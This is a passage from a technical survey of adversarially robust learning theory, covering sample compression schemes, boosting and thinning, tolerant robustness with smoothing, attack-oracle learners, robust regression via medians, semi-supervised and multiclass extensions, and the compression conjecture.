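3. Lower the weights of the points that this output labels correctly, and return to step 2. After O(log K) rounds, up to a term for the number of examples, at least 5/9 of the outputs are correct at every perturbation.
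4. Draw O(d*) of the outputs at random, repeating until their majority vote is correct at every perturbation, and return that vote.

The outer procedure runs on the whole training set:

1. List all perturbations of all m examples and give them equal weights.
2. Draw O(d·d*·log d*) of these points according to the weights, replace them with their parents, and run the inner procedure on the parents.
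3. Lower the weights of the points that the resulting vote labels correctly, and return to step 2, for O(log(mK)) rounds in total.
4. Draw O(d*·log d*) of the votes at random, repeating until their majority vote is correct on the whole inflated set.

The final predictor is a majority vote of majority votes. The inner procedure thins each of its votes to O(d*) members, so these votes form a class of VC dimension O(d·d*·log d*). This dimension determines how many points the outer procedure draws, which keeps K out of the sample bound. Without thinning, each inner vote would have about log K members, and the outer procedure would have to draw more points.

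The outer thinning requires a bound on the dual dimension of this class. Suppose we have q votes with k members each. Each point receives a row of labels from the qk predictors involved, and at most (eqk/d*)^d* different rows are possible. Shattering the q votes requires 2^q different rows, so q is at most of order d*·log k. With k = O(d*), the dual dimension is O(d*·log d*).

The learner keeps one block of examples for each vote that survives the outer thinning, so the scheme has size

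k = O(d·d*²·log² d*).

The inner procedure can draw its random choices from a seed fixed before the data arrive, so the same block always rebuilds the same vote. The sample bound is of order (k/ε)·log(k/ε) + (1/ε)·log(1/δ) for any K. Replacing RERM with an ordinary learner makes the scheme larger by a factor of about d*·log² d*. For d = d* = 10, ignoring constants, the scheme grows from 100 examples to about 5,300.

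The number of calls to A still depends on K. It is of order (log m + log K)² + log(1/δ), because each outer round runs a full inner procedure. The proof uses 112·ln(mK) rounds at each level, so there can be up to about 1.7 million successful calls when m = 1,000 and K = 100, and up to about 5.4 million when K = 1,000,000.

Some dependence on K is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues prove that, unless the training set has more than K⁹/8 examples, for any such reduction there is an ordinary learner with error ε that it must call at least log K/log(2/ε) times, even if the learner's outputs have VC dimension 1. In their proof, the ordinary learner has a chain of hypotheses that ends in the target. Each hypothesis corrects all but a fraction ε/2 of the remaining errors in every group of K perturbed points, and the learner returns the earliest one with error at most ε on the data it receives.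 Errors therefore remain until the reduction has obtained the whole chain, which takes about log K/log(2/ε) calls. For ε = 1/3 and K = 1,000,000 this is only 8 calls, far below the upper bound.

Storing a weight for every inflated point takes memory proportional to K. Because a perturbation's weight depends only on how many earlier predictors label it correctly, the learner can avoid storing the weights if it has a procedure that samples from U(x) in proportion to them and computes their total. For some perturbation maps, no such procedure is likely to make the whole computation efficient. Montasser and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Bubeck and colleagues that, under plausible assumptions, some problems that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense are intractable to learn robustly.

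### Competing with a slightly stronger adversary

For infinite perturbation sets, log K is infinite, so neither bound that uses it applies. Tolerance makes the problem finite again when the perturbation sets are balls. The adversary can move an input by up to r, but the learner's robust risk only has to come within ε of the best risk in H at the larger radius (1 + γ)r. In the realizable case, some hypothesis has zero robust risk at the larger radius. Ashtiani and colleagues, who introduced this model in 2022, argue that the exact value of r is usually somewhat arbitrary anyway.

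The slack allows the learner to smooth its predictor. To label an input z, it takes the majority label of the predictor over the ball of radius γr around z. If z is within r of a training example x, this small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x. In Euclidean space with Δ dimensions, it fills a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^Δ of the larger ball. Let

β = (1/3)·(γ/(1 + γ))^Δ.

A predictor that errs on at most a fraction β of the large ball errs on at most a third of the small one, even if all its errors lie there, so its smoothed version is correct at z. In the plane with γ = 1/2, the small disc covers 1/9 of the large one's area, so β is 1/27.

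The vote therefore no longer has to be correct at every point in the larger balls. Ashtiani and colleagues pick one of the m training examples at random and then a random point from its larger ball. Each example is picked with probability 1/m, so if the vote errs on this random point with probability at most β/m, it errs on at most a fraction β of each ball.

A finite sample of such random points replaces the groups and representatives of the general scheme. By uniform convergence, a large enough sample estimates the error of every possible vote of T hypotheses to within β/(2m). The learner then boosts on this sample until the error there is at most β/(2m). As before, it gets each weak hypothesis by drawing O(d) sample points and running RERM on their parents, now with the larger balls as perturbation sets. After T rounds, the vote's error on the sample is at most e^(−T/18), so

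T = 18 ln(2m/β)

rounds are enough. For m = 1,000 in the plane with γ = 1/2, T is 197. In 100 dimensions it is 2,135, although β has shrunk to about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹.

The compressed sequence consists of the parents from all T rounds, and the reconstruction function runs RERM on each block, takes the vote and smooths it. Since log(1/β) grows like Δ·log(1 + 1/γ), the scheme has size of order

d·(log m + Δ·log(1 + 1/γ)),

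up to logarithmic factors. The compression lemma gives a sample bound of order (d·Δ·log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε, again up to logarithmic factors. The bound is linear in d because each weak hypothesis takes O(d) examples, and the learner doesn't need to thin the vote, so d* never enters. It is linear in Δ because boosting lowers the error exponentially with the number of rounds. In other metric spaces, the doubling dimension takes the place of Δ, up to a constant factor. The agnostic reduction gives the same bound with ε² in place of ε.

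The same paper has a simpler method that does not use boosting, but its bound grows exponentially with the dimension. The method replaces each training example with one random point from its larger ball, trains an ordinary learner once and smooths the result. By Markov's inequality, if the learner's ordinary error on such random points is at most εβ, then all but a fraction ε of inputs have at most a fraction β of their ball misclassified. Reaching that error takes about d/(εβ) examples, so the bound contains 1/β rather than log(1/β).

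This simpler method can fail without tolerance. Suppose the input is −1 (label 0) or 1 (label 1), each with probability 1/2, and the adversary can move it by any distance below 1. Only the threshold at exactly 0 has zero robust risk, and an ordinary learner that sees random perturbations has almost no chance of choosing it. Any other threshold near 0 has robust risk 1/2. With tolerance, the learner is compared with the best threshold at radius 1 + γ, where the perturbation balls around the two inputs overlap and even the best threshold has robust risk 1/2.

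### One call to RERM, followed by smoothing

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues found that the compression scheme isn't necessary for this kind of bound. In the realizable case, their learner runs RERM once on the whole training set, with the larger balls as perturbation sets, and smooths the single hypothesis it gets.

The proof reduces the problem to finite perturbation sets. It chooses a finite set of test points in each larger ball so that every hypothesis wrong on at least a fraction β of the ball errs at one of them. Standard VC theory guarantees that O(d/β) points suffice. If the smoothed hypothesis errs at some z within r of x, then the original hypothesis is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z. This region makes up at least a fraction (3/2)β of the larger ball around x, so the original hypothesis errs at one of the test points.

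The robust risk of the smoothed hypothesis is therefore at most the risk of the original one against an adversary restricted to the test points. That adversary has K = O(d/β) choices, so the robust loss class has VC dimension of order d·log(d/β), and uniform convergence applies. RERM made no error anywhere in the larger balls around the training examples, so it made none at their test points either. The resulting sample bound, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε, is of order

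(d·(log d + Δ·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The learner never has to construct the test points, which appear only in the proof.

For the agnostic setting, Ashtiani and colleagues use a grid fine enough that every input is within γr of a grid point. RERM now considers only the grid points in each larger ball, and the final predictor gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. If z is within r of x, then z's nearest grid point is within (1 + γ)r of x, so any error at z is also an error at a grid point that RERM considered. They call the output "almost proper" because it is a hypothesis from H whose decision boundary has moved slightly to follow the grid.

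To prove that tolerance doesn't make fully proper learning possible in general, they modify the hard class with private points. A hypothesis that had one private point near a training input x now has an infinite sequence of them, at x + r/p, x + r/p², x + r/p³ and so on, where p is a prime assigned only to that hypothesis. Because the primes differ, still no two hypotheses share a private point, and the VC dimension is still 1. The sequence converges to x, so the hypothesis fails near x against an adversary with any positive radius. Using the larger radius in the comparison therefore doesn't make the learner's task easier, and the earlier argument against proper learners applies again.

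Smoothing completely repairs these hypotheses. Each has only countably many private points, which have zero volume and so never affect the majority label over a ball. Prediction takes more computation, however, because the learner usually has to estimate that label by sampling points around each input.

### When an attack is the only access to U

All of these learners require the perturbation set to be known. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* drops this assumption and gives the learner only the attack procedure from the general reduction. Given a predictor, this procedure either finds a perturbation that fools it or reports that none exists.

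An ordinary learner is no longer enough, because Montasser and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for some choice of U and an ordinary learner whose outputs have VC dimension 1, a reduction needs at least K calls to the attack. An online learner helps. It receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label, and then sees the correct one. The Littlestone dimension L of H is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on every deterministic online learner while keeping all the labels consistent with some hypothesis in H. The Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than L mistakes on such labels.

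L is at least d, because the opponent can present a shattered set and call every prediction wrong, but L can be much larger than d. For a class of n thresholds, the opponent can always ask about a point that splits the remaining thresholds in half, so L is about log₂ n. For the class of all thresholds on the real line, the opponent can keep doing this forever, so L is infinite, although d = 1.

The simplest learner in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* repeatedly goes through the training set, attacking the current predictor at each example. Whenever an attack succeeds, it passes the perturbation and its correct label to an online learner, which updates the predictor. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

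Suppose H contains the eight thresholds 0.5, 1.5, …, 7.5, so that L = 3. The training examples are again 0 and 3 with label 0, and 6 and 9 with label 1. The adversary can move an input by up to 1, but the learner doesn't know this limit. The online learner takes a majority vote of the thresholds that are still consistent with its data, and outputs 1 in a tie. Its initial threshold is therefore 3.5. The attack at 3 might return 3.8, which leaves the thresholds from 4.5 upwards and moves the learner's threshold to 5.5. The attack at 6 might then return 5.2, which leaves only 4.5. No later attack succeeds, so the learner stops after two passes and eight calls.

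Every successful attack is a mistake by the online learner, so there are at most L successful attacks, and the learner makes at most m(L + 1) calls. The procedure is also a robust compression scheme of size at most L. The learner keeps the training examples that the successful attacks perturbed, here 3 and 6, and rebuilds the predictor by running the same procedure on them. Deleting any other training example leaves the output unchanged. This property, called stability, removes the logarithmic factor from the usual compression bound, giving a sample bound of order (L + log(1/δ))/ε.

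The 2020 paper uses fewer calls by attacking the online learner's current predictor on fresh examples and stopping once a predictor withstands attacks on enough of them. A predictor with robust risk above ε withstands attacks on t fresh examples with probability at most e^(−εt), and the learner updates at most L times, so about 2(L/ε)·log(L/δ) examples and as many calls are enough. For OR functions of 100 binary inputs, an online learner makes at most 100 mistakes, so L = 100 and the bound at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 is about 18,400.

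The number of examples doesn't have to grow with L. The learner can use the cycling procedure in place of RERM to build the pool, find the representatives through attacks, and then boost and thin as in the general scheme. Its sample bound depends only on d and d*, but running the cycling procedure on so many subsets takes a very large number of attacks. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors:

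| Learner | Training examples | Attack calls |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for a predictor to survive | L/ε | L/ε |
| Cycles through the training set | L/ε | L²/ε |
| Inflates and compresses | d·d*²/ε | 2^O(d²·d*²·log² d*) · L + d·d*²/ε |

For thresholds on 64-bit numbers, L is 64 while d and d* are 1, so compression reduces the sample bound by a factor of 64, ignoring constants. In the agnostic setting, the compression bound has ε² in place of ε, but the number of calls rises to about 2^m·L because the learner searches for the largest robustly realizable subset. A weighted vote over hypotheses needs only about m² calls, with m of order (L·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², and guarantees robust risk at most twice the best in H, plus ε.

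Some dependence on the Littlestone dimension L is unavoidable. For n thresholds, even a learner that knows the distribution D exactly needs at least (1/2)·log₂(n − 1) attack calls for some perturbation map. It has to find the boundary between the perturbations with label 0 and those with label 1, and each answer may do little more than halve the possibilities. The lower bound for general classes is much weaker, of order log log L, but it still grows without limit as L increases. A class is therefore learnable in this model, for every perturbation map, exactly when L is finite. This excludes thresholds on the real line, which RERM learns easily when it knows U. Particular perturbation maps can be easier. For example, an efficient method learns halfspaces against a broad range of maps, using a number of calls that depends on the numerical precision.

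These results assume a perfect attack, which is generally intractable to compute. Practical attacks, such as projected gradient descent, can miss a perturbation that fools the predictor. With an imperfect attack, the method that waits for a survivor still guarantees low error in the realizable setting with about (L/ε)·log(L/δ) examples and calls, but only against that particular attack, and a stronger one may still succeed. The compression argument no longer applies, because it requires the attack to certify that the vote is correct on every perturbation. If the learner can keep updating after deployment and receives the correct label after each successful attack, at most L attacks succeed in total, even if the attacker changes its strategy over time.

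## Does the method carry over to real-valued prediction and unlabelled data?

Suppose a model estimates from a scan what fraction of a lung is diseased, so its predictions and the true labels are numbers between 0 and 1. In this regression problem, the adversary can cause errors of different sizes. Attias and Hanneke (2024) adapted the compression scheme to regression in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions*.

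They consider two losses. The first is the worst error the adversary can cause on an example (x, y), raised to a fixed power p ≥ 1:

max over z in U(x) of |h(z) − y|^p.

If the true fraction is 0.45 and the adversary can move the prediction anywhere between 0.42 and 0.55, the worst error is 0.10. The loss is then 0.10 for p = 1 and 0.01 for p = 2. The learner's average loss on fresh examples must be within ε of the best average loss achievable in H.

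The second is a cutoff loss, which is 1 if the worst error is at least η and 0 otherwise. In the example it is 1 for η = 0.05 and 0 for η = 0.2. The learner gets slack β, so its risk at the cutoff η + β is compared with the best risk in H at the cutoff η. The realizable setting assumes that some function in H has zero risk at the cutoff η.

### Shattering with a margin

For real-valued functions, the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. H shatters the points x₁, …, x_k at scale γ if there are levels r₁, …, r_k such that, for every way of labelling the points "above" or "below", some function in H is at least γ above the level at each point labelled "above" and at least γ below it at each point labelled "below". The dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest set that H shatters at scale γ.

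With γ = 0.1, the nondecreasing functions from the line to [0, 1] shatter any five points, using the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The function takes the value 0 or 0.2 at the first point, 0.2 or 0.4 at the second, and so on up to 0.8 or 1 at the fifth, and every combination is nondecreasing. They cannot shatter six points. A nondecreasing function can be 0.1 above the level at one point and 0.1 below the level at the next only if the level rises by at least 0.2, and all the levels must lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

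For this class, fat(γ) is 1/(2γ), rounded down. It is finite at every scale γ but grows without limit as γ shrinks, so a regression bound has to specify the scale.

The dual dimension fat*(γ) again swaps the roles of points and functions. It is 1 for nondecreasing functions, because two such functions can't each be high at a point where the other is low. Attias and Hanneke quote a bound on fat*(γ) of order (1/γ) · 2^(fat(γ/2)+1) for general classes. So the dual dimension is finite whenever the fat-shattering dimension is finite at every scale, but it can again be exponentially larger.

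### Why the binary proof needs changes

The binary scheme merges two inflated points if each hypothesis in the pool is either correct on both or wrong on both. In regression, a hypothesis might be off by 0.131 at one point and by 0.134 at another. Even a single hypothesis can then produce infinitely many different errors, so merging only points with identical errors would not make the inflated set finite.

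Boosting has a different problem, which is that a regression function can be equally wrong on every example. If a function is off by 0.3 everywhere, its weighted error is 0.3 under every weighting, so changing the weights won't force the learner to replace it.

The agnostic reduction also fails, because it sets aside the training examples on which the best hypothesis errs. In regression, the best function may be slightly off on every example, which would leave nothing to train on. A fixed cutoff for what counts as an error doesn't solve this, since the best function may be off by 0.01 on one example and by 0.4 on another. Attias and Hanneke show that a single cutoff for all examples gives a guarantee of order √L, where L is the best average loss in H for p = 1. If L is 0.01, the guaranteed bound on the loss is around 0.1.

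### A cutoff for each example

Their solution is to let the best function in H set a separate target for each training example. For p = 1, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Run RERM for the regression loss on the whole training set. Call the result h* and record its worst error ψ(x, y) on each training example. This number is the example's cutoff.
2. Inflate the training set.
3. For every subset of n training examples, find a function in H whose worst error on each of them is at most the example's cutoff plus ε. There always is one, because h* qualifies. These functions form the pool.
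4. Choose finitely many representatives, so that every inflated point has a representative at which each pool member's error is the same to within ε.
5. Run boosting on the representatives. A pool member counts as correct at a representative if its error there is at most the parent's cutoff plus 2ε.
6. Thin the resulting list of functions and predict with the median of those that remain.

Step 4 replaces exact agreement with approximate agreement. For a pool of P functions, a theorem on covering numbers, used here in place of Sauer's lemma, gives a set of representatives. The logarithm of the set's size is of order fat*(cε) · log²(P/ε), where c is a constant. The set is much smaller than the roughly (1/ε)^P different rows that rounding every error to a multiple of ε could produce.

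The representatives need slightly more information than in Attias and Hanneke's proof, which keeps only one label for each perturbed point. One label is enough in realizable classification because all parents of a point have the same label. In regression, two training examples with labels 0.2 and 0.4 can share a perturbation at which h* predicts 0.3. If both cutoffs are 0.1 and the learner keeps only the label 0.2, a prediction of 0.1 is within the cutoff, although it is 0.3 away from the other label. The learner should therefore list the shared point once for each parent.

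The learner must also account for the cutoffs when it merges points. A representative whose parent has a cutoff of 0.5 can't safely stand for a point whose parent has a cutoff of 0.1. The learner can sort the cutoffs into bins of width ε and merge points only within a bin. This multiplies the number of representatives by at most roughly 1/ε, so neither repair changes the bounds by more than logarithmic factors.

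For step 5, the pool must contain a weak hypothesis for every weighting of the representatives. Attias and Hanneke prove a guarantee that applies if the learner draws n representatives according to their weights, where n is of order fat(cε) up to logarithmic factors. With probability at least 2/3, every function in H whose error is at most the cutoff plus ε at all n draws has error at most the cutoff plus 2ε on at least two thirds of the total weight. An older theorem covered a single fixed cutoff. To let the cutoff vary between points, the proof subtracts each point's cutoff from the error and replaces negative results with 0. Neither operation increases the fat-shattering dimension.

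As in the binary scheme, the pool member built from the parents of such a set of representatives is then a weak hypothesis.

### Medians instead of majority votes

The boosting algorithm, MedBoost, gives each function a voting weight and ensures that, at every representative, functions with more than half of the total weight are correct. By step 4, those functions are nearly as accurate at every point the representative stands for. If more than half of the weight is on predictions inside an interval, the weighted median is inside it too.

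Suppose five equally weighted functions predict 0.41, 0.44, 0.45, 0.95 and 1.00 at a point with label 0.43, where an error of up to 0.05 is acceptable. Three of the predictions are within 0.05 of the label, and so is the median, 0.45. The average is 0.65 because the two bad predictions raise it.

Thinning works as before, except that the learner draws functions in proportion to their voting weights. About fat*(cε) functions are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Their unweighted median is within a few ε of each example's cutoff on every perturbation of that example.

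To rebuild a function, the reconstruction step needs the n examples the function was trained on and their cutoffs. It can't compute the cutoffs because they depend on the whole training set, so the scheme stores each one, rounded to a multiple of ε, using about log(1/ε) extra bits. The scheme's total size is of order fat(cε) · fat*(cε), up to logarithmic factors, and the agnostic compression bound then gives the number of training examples needed.

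Hanneke, Kontorovich and Sadigurschi had already used MedBoost for compression in ordinary regression, but only in the realizable case. According to Attias and Hanneke, no agnostic compression scheme for real-valued functions was known before theirs, even without an adversary.

### The bounds, and proper learning for convex classes

The following table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, as well as the separate term for the confidence δ:

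| Loss and setting | Prediction | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff loss, realizable | median | fat(cβ) · fat*(cβ) / ε |
| Cutoff loss, agnostic | median | fat(cβ) · fat*(cβ) / ε² |
| Power p, agnostic | median | fat(cε/p) · fat*(cε/p) / ε² |
| Power p, agnostic | average | fat(cε/p)³ · fat*(cε/p) / ε⁵ |

With the cutoff loss, every example has the same cutoff η, so the learner doesn't need the first step. The loss is also either 0 or 1, so the reduction from the agnostic to the realizable setting works again. The scale is β rather than ε because the slack β determines how precise the predictions must be, while ε is the fraction of examples on which they may fail. For the power loss, the scale shrinks with p because a small change in the error can change its p-th power by up to p times as much.

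The learner in the last row needs far more examples, but it also has the advantage of being proper when H is convex, because it predicts with an average. H is convex if every weighted average of functions in H is also in H. A learner that predicts with a median can be improper even when H is convex. For example, linear functions on [0, 1] with values in [0, 1] form a convex class, and the average of x, 1 − x and 0.3 is the constant 0.433…, which is in the class. Their median isn't linear, because it is 0.3 near both ends of the interval and rises to 0.5 in the middle.

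An average is sensitive to a few bad predictions, so it isn't enough for just over half of the functions to be accurate. Attias and Hanneke ensure that a fraction of about 1 − ε are accurate at every representative. The rest are each off by at most 1, so they add at most about ε to the average error. Each function must therefore be accurate on a fraction 1 − ε of the weight, and finding one takes n examples, where n is of order fat/ε.

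The learner doesn't thin this list, whose length is of order fat* · n² up to logarithmic factors, so it keeps about fat* · n³ examples, or fat³ · fat*/ε³. The agnostic compression bound divides this by ε², which gives the ε⁵ in the table. For nondecreasing functions with p = 1 and ε = 0.1, fat is 5 and fat* is 1, ignoring constants. The bound is about 500 examples for the median and 12.5 million for the average.

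This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for proper learners, because the hard class with private points isn't convex. If we treat its labels as numbers, the average of two of its hypotheses is 1/2 at their private points, and no hypothesis in the class takes that value.

Attias and Hanneke have no matching lower bound. Finite fat-shattering dimension is sufficient for robust regression, but they leave open what is necessary.

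### Letting a few labels label the rest

In semi-supervised learning, the learner receives a small labelled sample and a larger unlabelled one from the same distribution. For example, a hospital may have thousands of scans but only enough of a radiologist's time to label a few hundred. In ordinary classification, unlabelled data doesn't reduce the number of labels needed in the worst case, but *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* proves that it can in robust learning.

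The relevant dimension, VC_U, is the size of the largest set of inputs for which, however we assign 0s and 1s to them, some hypothesis in H gives every perturbation of each input that input's assigned label. VC_U is never larger than d, and it can be much smaller.

Suppose the unperturbed inputs come in n pairs, 3 and 5, 13 and 15, 23 and 25, and so on, and the adversary can move an input by up to 1. The perturbation sets of 3 and 5 are [2, 4] and [4, 6], which share only the point 4. Every hypothesis outputs 1 on the rest of [2, 4] and 0 on the rest of [4, 6], but may output either label at 4. The other pairs work the same way, and H contains all 2^n hypotheses of this kind. H shatters the n shared points, so d = n. But no hypothesis outputs 0 on all of [2, 4] or 1 on all of [4, 6], and the same holds for the other pairs, so VC_U = 0.

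If the distribution is robustly realizable, it contains at most one input from each pair. The correct output at 4 is 1 if 3 occurs and 0 if 5 occurs. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs and the distribution is uniform over one member of each. After 100 labelled examples, at least 900 pairs are still unseen. A learner has to guess the correct outputs at their shared points, so its expected robust risk is at least 45% when each member of a pair is equally likely to be the one that occurs. Since 3 always has label 1 and 5 always has label 0, the learner would get as much information from an unlabelled input as from a labelled one. For fixed ε and δ, supervised learning needs a number of labels proportional to n, while the semi-supervised learner needs a constant number of labels and about n unlabelled inputs.

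The general algorithm has three steps:

1. Replace each hypothesis with a partial one, which is undefined at x if the original labels two members of U(x) differently. Treat "undefined" as an error, and use the labelled sample to learn a predictor h₁ with ordinary error at most ε/3.
2. Label the unlabelled sample with h₁.
3. Run an agnostic robust learner on this newly labelled sample, with accuracy ε/3.

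The class of partial hypotheses has VC dimension VC_U, so the first step needs only about VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors and a log(1/δ)/ε term. The predictor h₁ only has to be accurate on unperturbed inputs, so it may still be easy to attack. The algorithm therefore trains a second predictor.

With ε = 0.03, for example, h₁ mislabels at most 1% of inputs. Some hypothesis in H is robustly correct under the true labels, so its robust risk under h₁'s labels is at most 1%. The agnostic learner adds at most 1% to this, for a total of at most 2%. Measuring against the true labels instead adds at most another 1%, so the final robust risk is at most 3%.

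The algorithm uses compression in its first and third steps. In the first, it boosts predictors from another learning method and applies the ordinary compression bound. Fitting the partial class to the labels isn't enough, because uniform convergence can fail for partial hypotheses. The third step uses Montasser and colleagues' agnostic robust scheme. The best hypothesis in that step has robust risk of at most ε/3, so a compression bound that accounts for the low error rate reduces the unlabelled sample size from order d·d*/ε² to order d·d*/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

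Any better agnostic robust learner improves the third step. If the agnostic reduction uses Montasser's 2026 bagging method as its weak learner, the compressed sample has size O(d log m), so about d/ε unlabelled inputs are enough, again up to logarithmic factors. The 2026 proofs also reduced the algorithm's original advantage over supervised learning in the number of labels needed. In 2022, the best supervised bound was d·d*/ε, while even a simpler version of the algorithm, which learned H itself in the first step, needed only about d/ε labels. Supervised robust learning now needs only about d/ε labels too, but the full algorithm may still need fewer, with VC_U in place of d.

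Unlabelled data doesn't stop proper learners from failing on the hard class with private points. All the examples in that class have label 1, so the labels carry no information. A proper learner does succeed if it knows exactly which inputs can occur, because it can then discard every hypothesis whose label changes within the perturbation set of any such input, and fit the rest to the labelled sample.

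The guarantee is weaker in the agnostic setting. If the best robust risk in H is r, the three steps give a robust risk of at most 3r + ε with about VC_U/ε² labels. For some classes, such as the one with pairs, guaranteeing r + ε requires a number of labels that grows with n, even if the learner knows the input distribution exactly. With only about VC_U labels, no learner can guarantee a factor below 3/2 for every class. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* leaves open which factor between 3/2 and 3 is the best possible.

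### More than two labels

The binary scheme needs almost no changes for classification with several labels, because a prediction is still either right or wrong. The graph dimension replaces d. It is the size of the largest set of points that we can give reference labels so that, for every subset, some hypothesis outputs the reference label on exactly the points in that subset. With two labels, the graph dimension equals the VC dimension.

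For example, suppose a classifier uses two thresholds on a score to sort scans into "healthy", "unclear" and "diseased". Take two scans with different scores and give both the reference label "unclear". By moving the thresholds, we can make the classifier output "unclear" on both scans, on either one alone, or on neither. No set of three scans allows every such combination of matches and mismatches, whatever reference labels we choose, so the graph dimension is 2.

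The proof applies to the class of error functions, which contains one function for each hypothesis h in H. This function takes a labelled point (z, y) and returns 1 if h(z) ≠ y and 0 otherwise. The class is binary, and its VC dimension is the graph dimension of H, denoted g. Its dual VC dimension, g*, is below 2^(g+1) by Assouad's bound.

O(g) examples are then enough to find a weak hypothesis, and g* limits the number of groups of inflated points. Thinning leaves O(g*) voters. At every inflated point, more than half of them are correct, so the vote returns the correct label. The scheme has size O(g·g*), and the realizable and agnostic sample bounds hold with g·g* in place of d·d*.

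With infinitely many labels, the graph dimension can be infinite even for a class that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense. For each set A of inputs, let h_A output the name of A on the inputs in A and 0 on all others. A learner can output 0 everywhere until it sees a nonzero label, which identifies A, so about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) examples are enough. But for any subset of a finite set of inputs, some h_A outputs 0 on exactly that subset. With 0 as the reference label at every point, the graph dimension is therefore infinite when there are infinitely many inputs, and the compression bound gives no guarantee for this class.

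## How small can a robust compression scheme be?

The O(d·d*) scheme leaves two questions open. The first is whether a smaller scheme exists when d is finite. The second concerns classes of infinite VC dimension, which the construction doesn't cover. Some of these classes are robustly learnable, and each of them may or may not have a robust scheme of some fixed size.

### The compression conjecture

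For ordinary classification, Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that every class of VC dimension d has a compression scheme of size O(d). They had schemes of size d for maximum classes (such as thresholds), which produce as many labellings on every finite set of points as Sauer's lemma allows. Some classes need at least d examples, such as the class of functions that output 1 on at most d natural numbers. But according to Cai and colleagues, nobody has found a class that needs more than d labelled examples.

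Floyd and Warmuth also suggested proving the conjecture by placing any given class inside a maximum class of VC dimension O(d) and using the larger class's scheme. *Sample compression schemes for balls in structurally sparse graphs* (2026) recounts how this plan failed, even with the broader family of extremal classes, which also have schemes as small as their VC dimension. The plan failed because adding hypotheses to a class can't lower its dual dimension d*, and an extremal class of VC dimension k has a dual dimension of at most 2k + 1. A class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047 therefore fits only into extremal classes of VC dimension at least 1,023.

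Moran and Yehudayoff proved the first bound that holds for all classes and depends only on d, but it is exponential in d. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still listed an exponential gap between the known bounds. Cai and colleagues closed most of this gap in November with a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits of extra information. They report that an AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon obtained the result autonomously. Whether a scheme of size O(d) always exists remains open.

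Moran and Yehudayoff keep a separate block of examples for each of O(d*) voters, whereas the new scheme encodes all the voters together. It fixes an order on H in advance and keeps a set W of training points, whose labels it doesn't need. For each labelling of W that H can produce, the reconstruction function takes the first hypothesis in the order with that labelling as a voter. For example, if H is the class of thresholds and W has two points, there are three possible labellings and so three voters. Another O(d log d) labelled examples determine the voters' weights.

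Choosing W is the hard part. W divides H into cells of hypotheses that agree on W, and the first hypothesis in a cell may be wrong on many other training points. Cai and colleagues add points to W in rounds to split such cells. They show that each round either produces good enough voters or raises the entropy of a probability distribution over the cells by a constant amount. Sauer's lemma bounds the entropy by d·log₂(|W| + 1), so the process ends after O(d log d) rounds.

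### From an ordinary scheme to a robust one

An ordinary compression scheme of size O(d) would not automatically yield a robust one of size O(d). *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) shows how to convert an ordinary scheme of size f(d) into a robust one when each perturbation set has at most K members. The learner applies the ordinary scheme to the inflated set, which contains every perturbation of every training point. For each perturbed point the scheme selects, the learner stores the original training point and about log₂ K bits that identify the perturbation. The robust scheme therefore has size O(f(d)·log K).

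With Cai and colleagues' scheme, this becomes O(d² log² d · log K), which doesn't depend on d*. For d = 20 and K = 100, it comes to about 50,000, ignoring constants and taking logarithms to base 2, while d·d* can be about 42 million. But the bound is useless for very large perturbation sets, and it doesn't cover infinite ones.

The log K disappears if the ordinary scheme is stable, meaning that deleting examples it didn't keep never changes which ones it keeps. The learner applies the scheme to the inflated set and stores only the parents of the kept points. The reconstruction function inflates these parents again and runs the compression function on the result. Stability guarantees that it selects the same perturbed points as before, because the only points missing are ones the scheme didn't keep.

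The rectangle scheme is stable. If (1.9, 3) is the leftmost positive point in the inflated set, it is still the leftmost after the learner discards everything except the perturbations of the four kept parents. Halfspaces also have stable schemes of size O(d), so with finite perturbation sets they have robust schemes of size O(d) instead of the order d² from the general construction.

Attias and colleagues leave open whether, without stability, an ordinary scheme of size f(d) always implies a robust scheme of size O(f(d)). Cai and colleagues' scheme shows the difficulty. Montasser and colleagues' construction could replace perturbed points with their parents because a hypothesis that is correct on additional perturbations is still a valid weak hypothesis. In Cai and colleagues' scheme, the exact points in W determine the cells and hence the voters, and these points can't be determined from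 their parents.

For infinite perturbation sets, even a stable ordinary scheme may not help, because its definition covers only finite samples. Suppose, for example, that an irrational threshold labels all the rational numbers. Any two irrational thresholds disagree at some rational number, so each needs a different compressed sequence. There are uncountably many irrational thresholds but only countably many finite sequences of labelled rationals, so no scheme can compress the labels for every threshold.

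The robust problem for thresholds is easier because there are only m parents. The learner can keep the example with label 0 whose perturbations reach furthest right and the example with label 1 whose perturbations reach furthest left. If several perturbation sets extend equally far, it keeps one that contains its endpoint, if any does. Any threshold that is correct on all perturbations of these two examples is correct on the whole inflated set.

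The linear sample bounds of 2026 also leave open whether the size of a robust compression scheme can be independent of the training set size m. Boosting the learners that achieve those bounds gives a scheme of size O(d log m), which still grows with m.

### When the VC dimension is infinite

Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives an example in which H consists of all functions on an infinite set of inputs, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. H shatters every finite set, so its VC dimension d is infinite. But a hypothesis with zero robust risk must give every input the same label, so a scheme can keep one training example and output its label everywhere.

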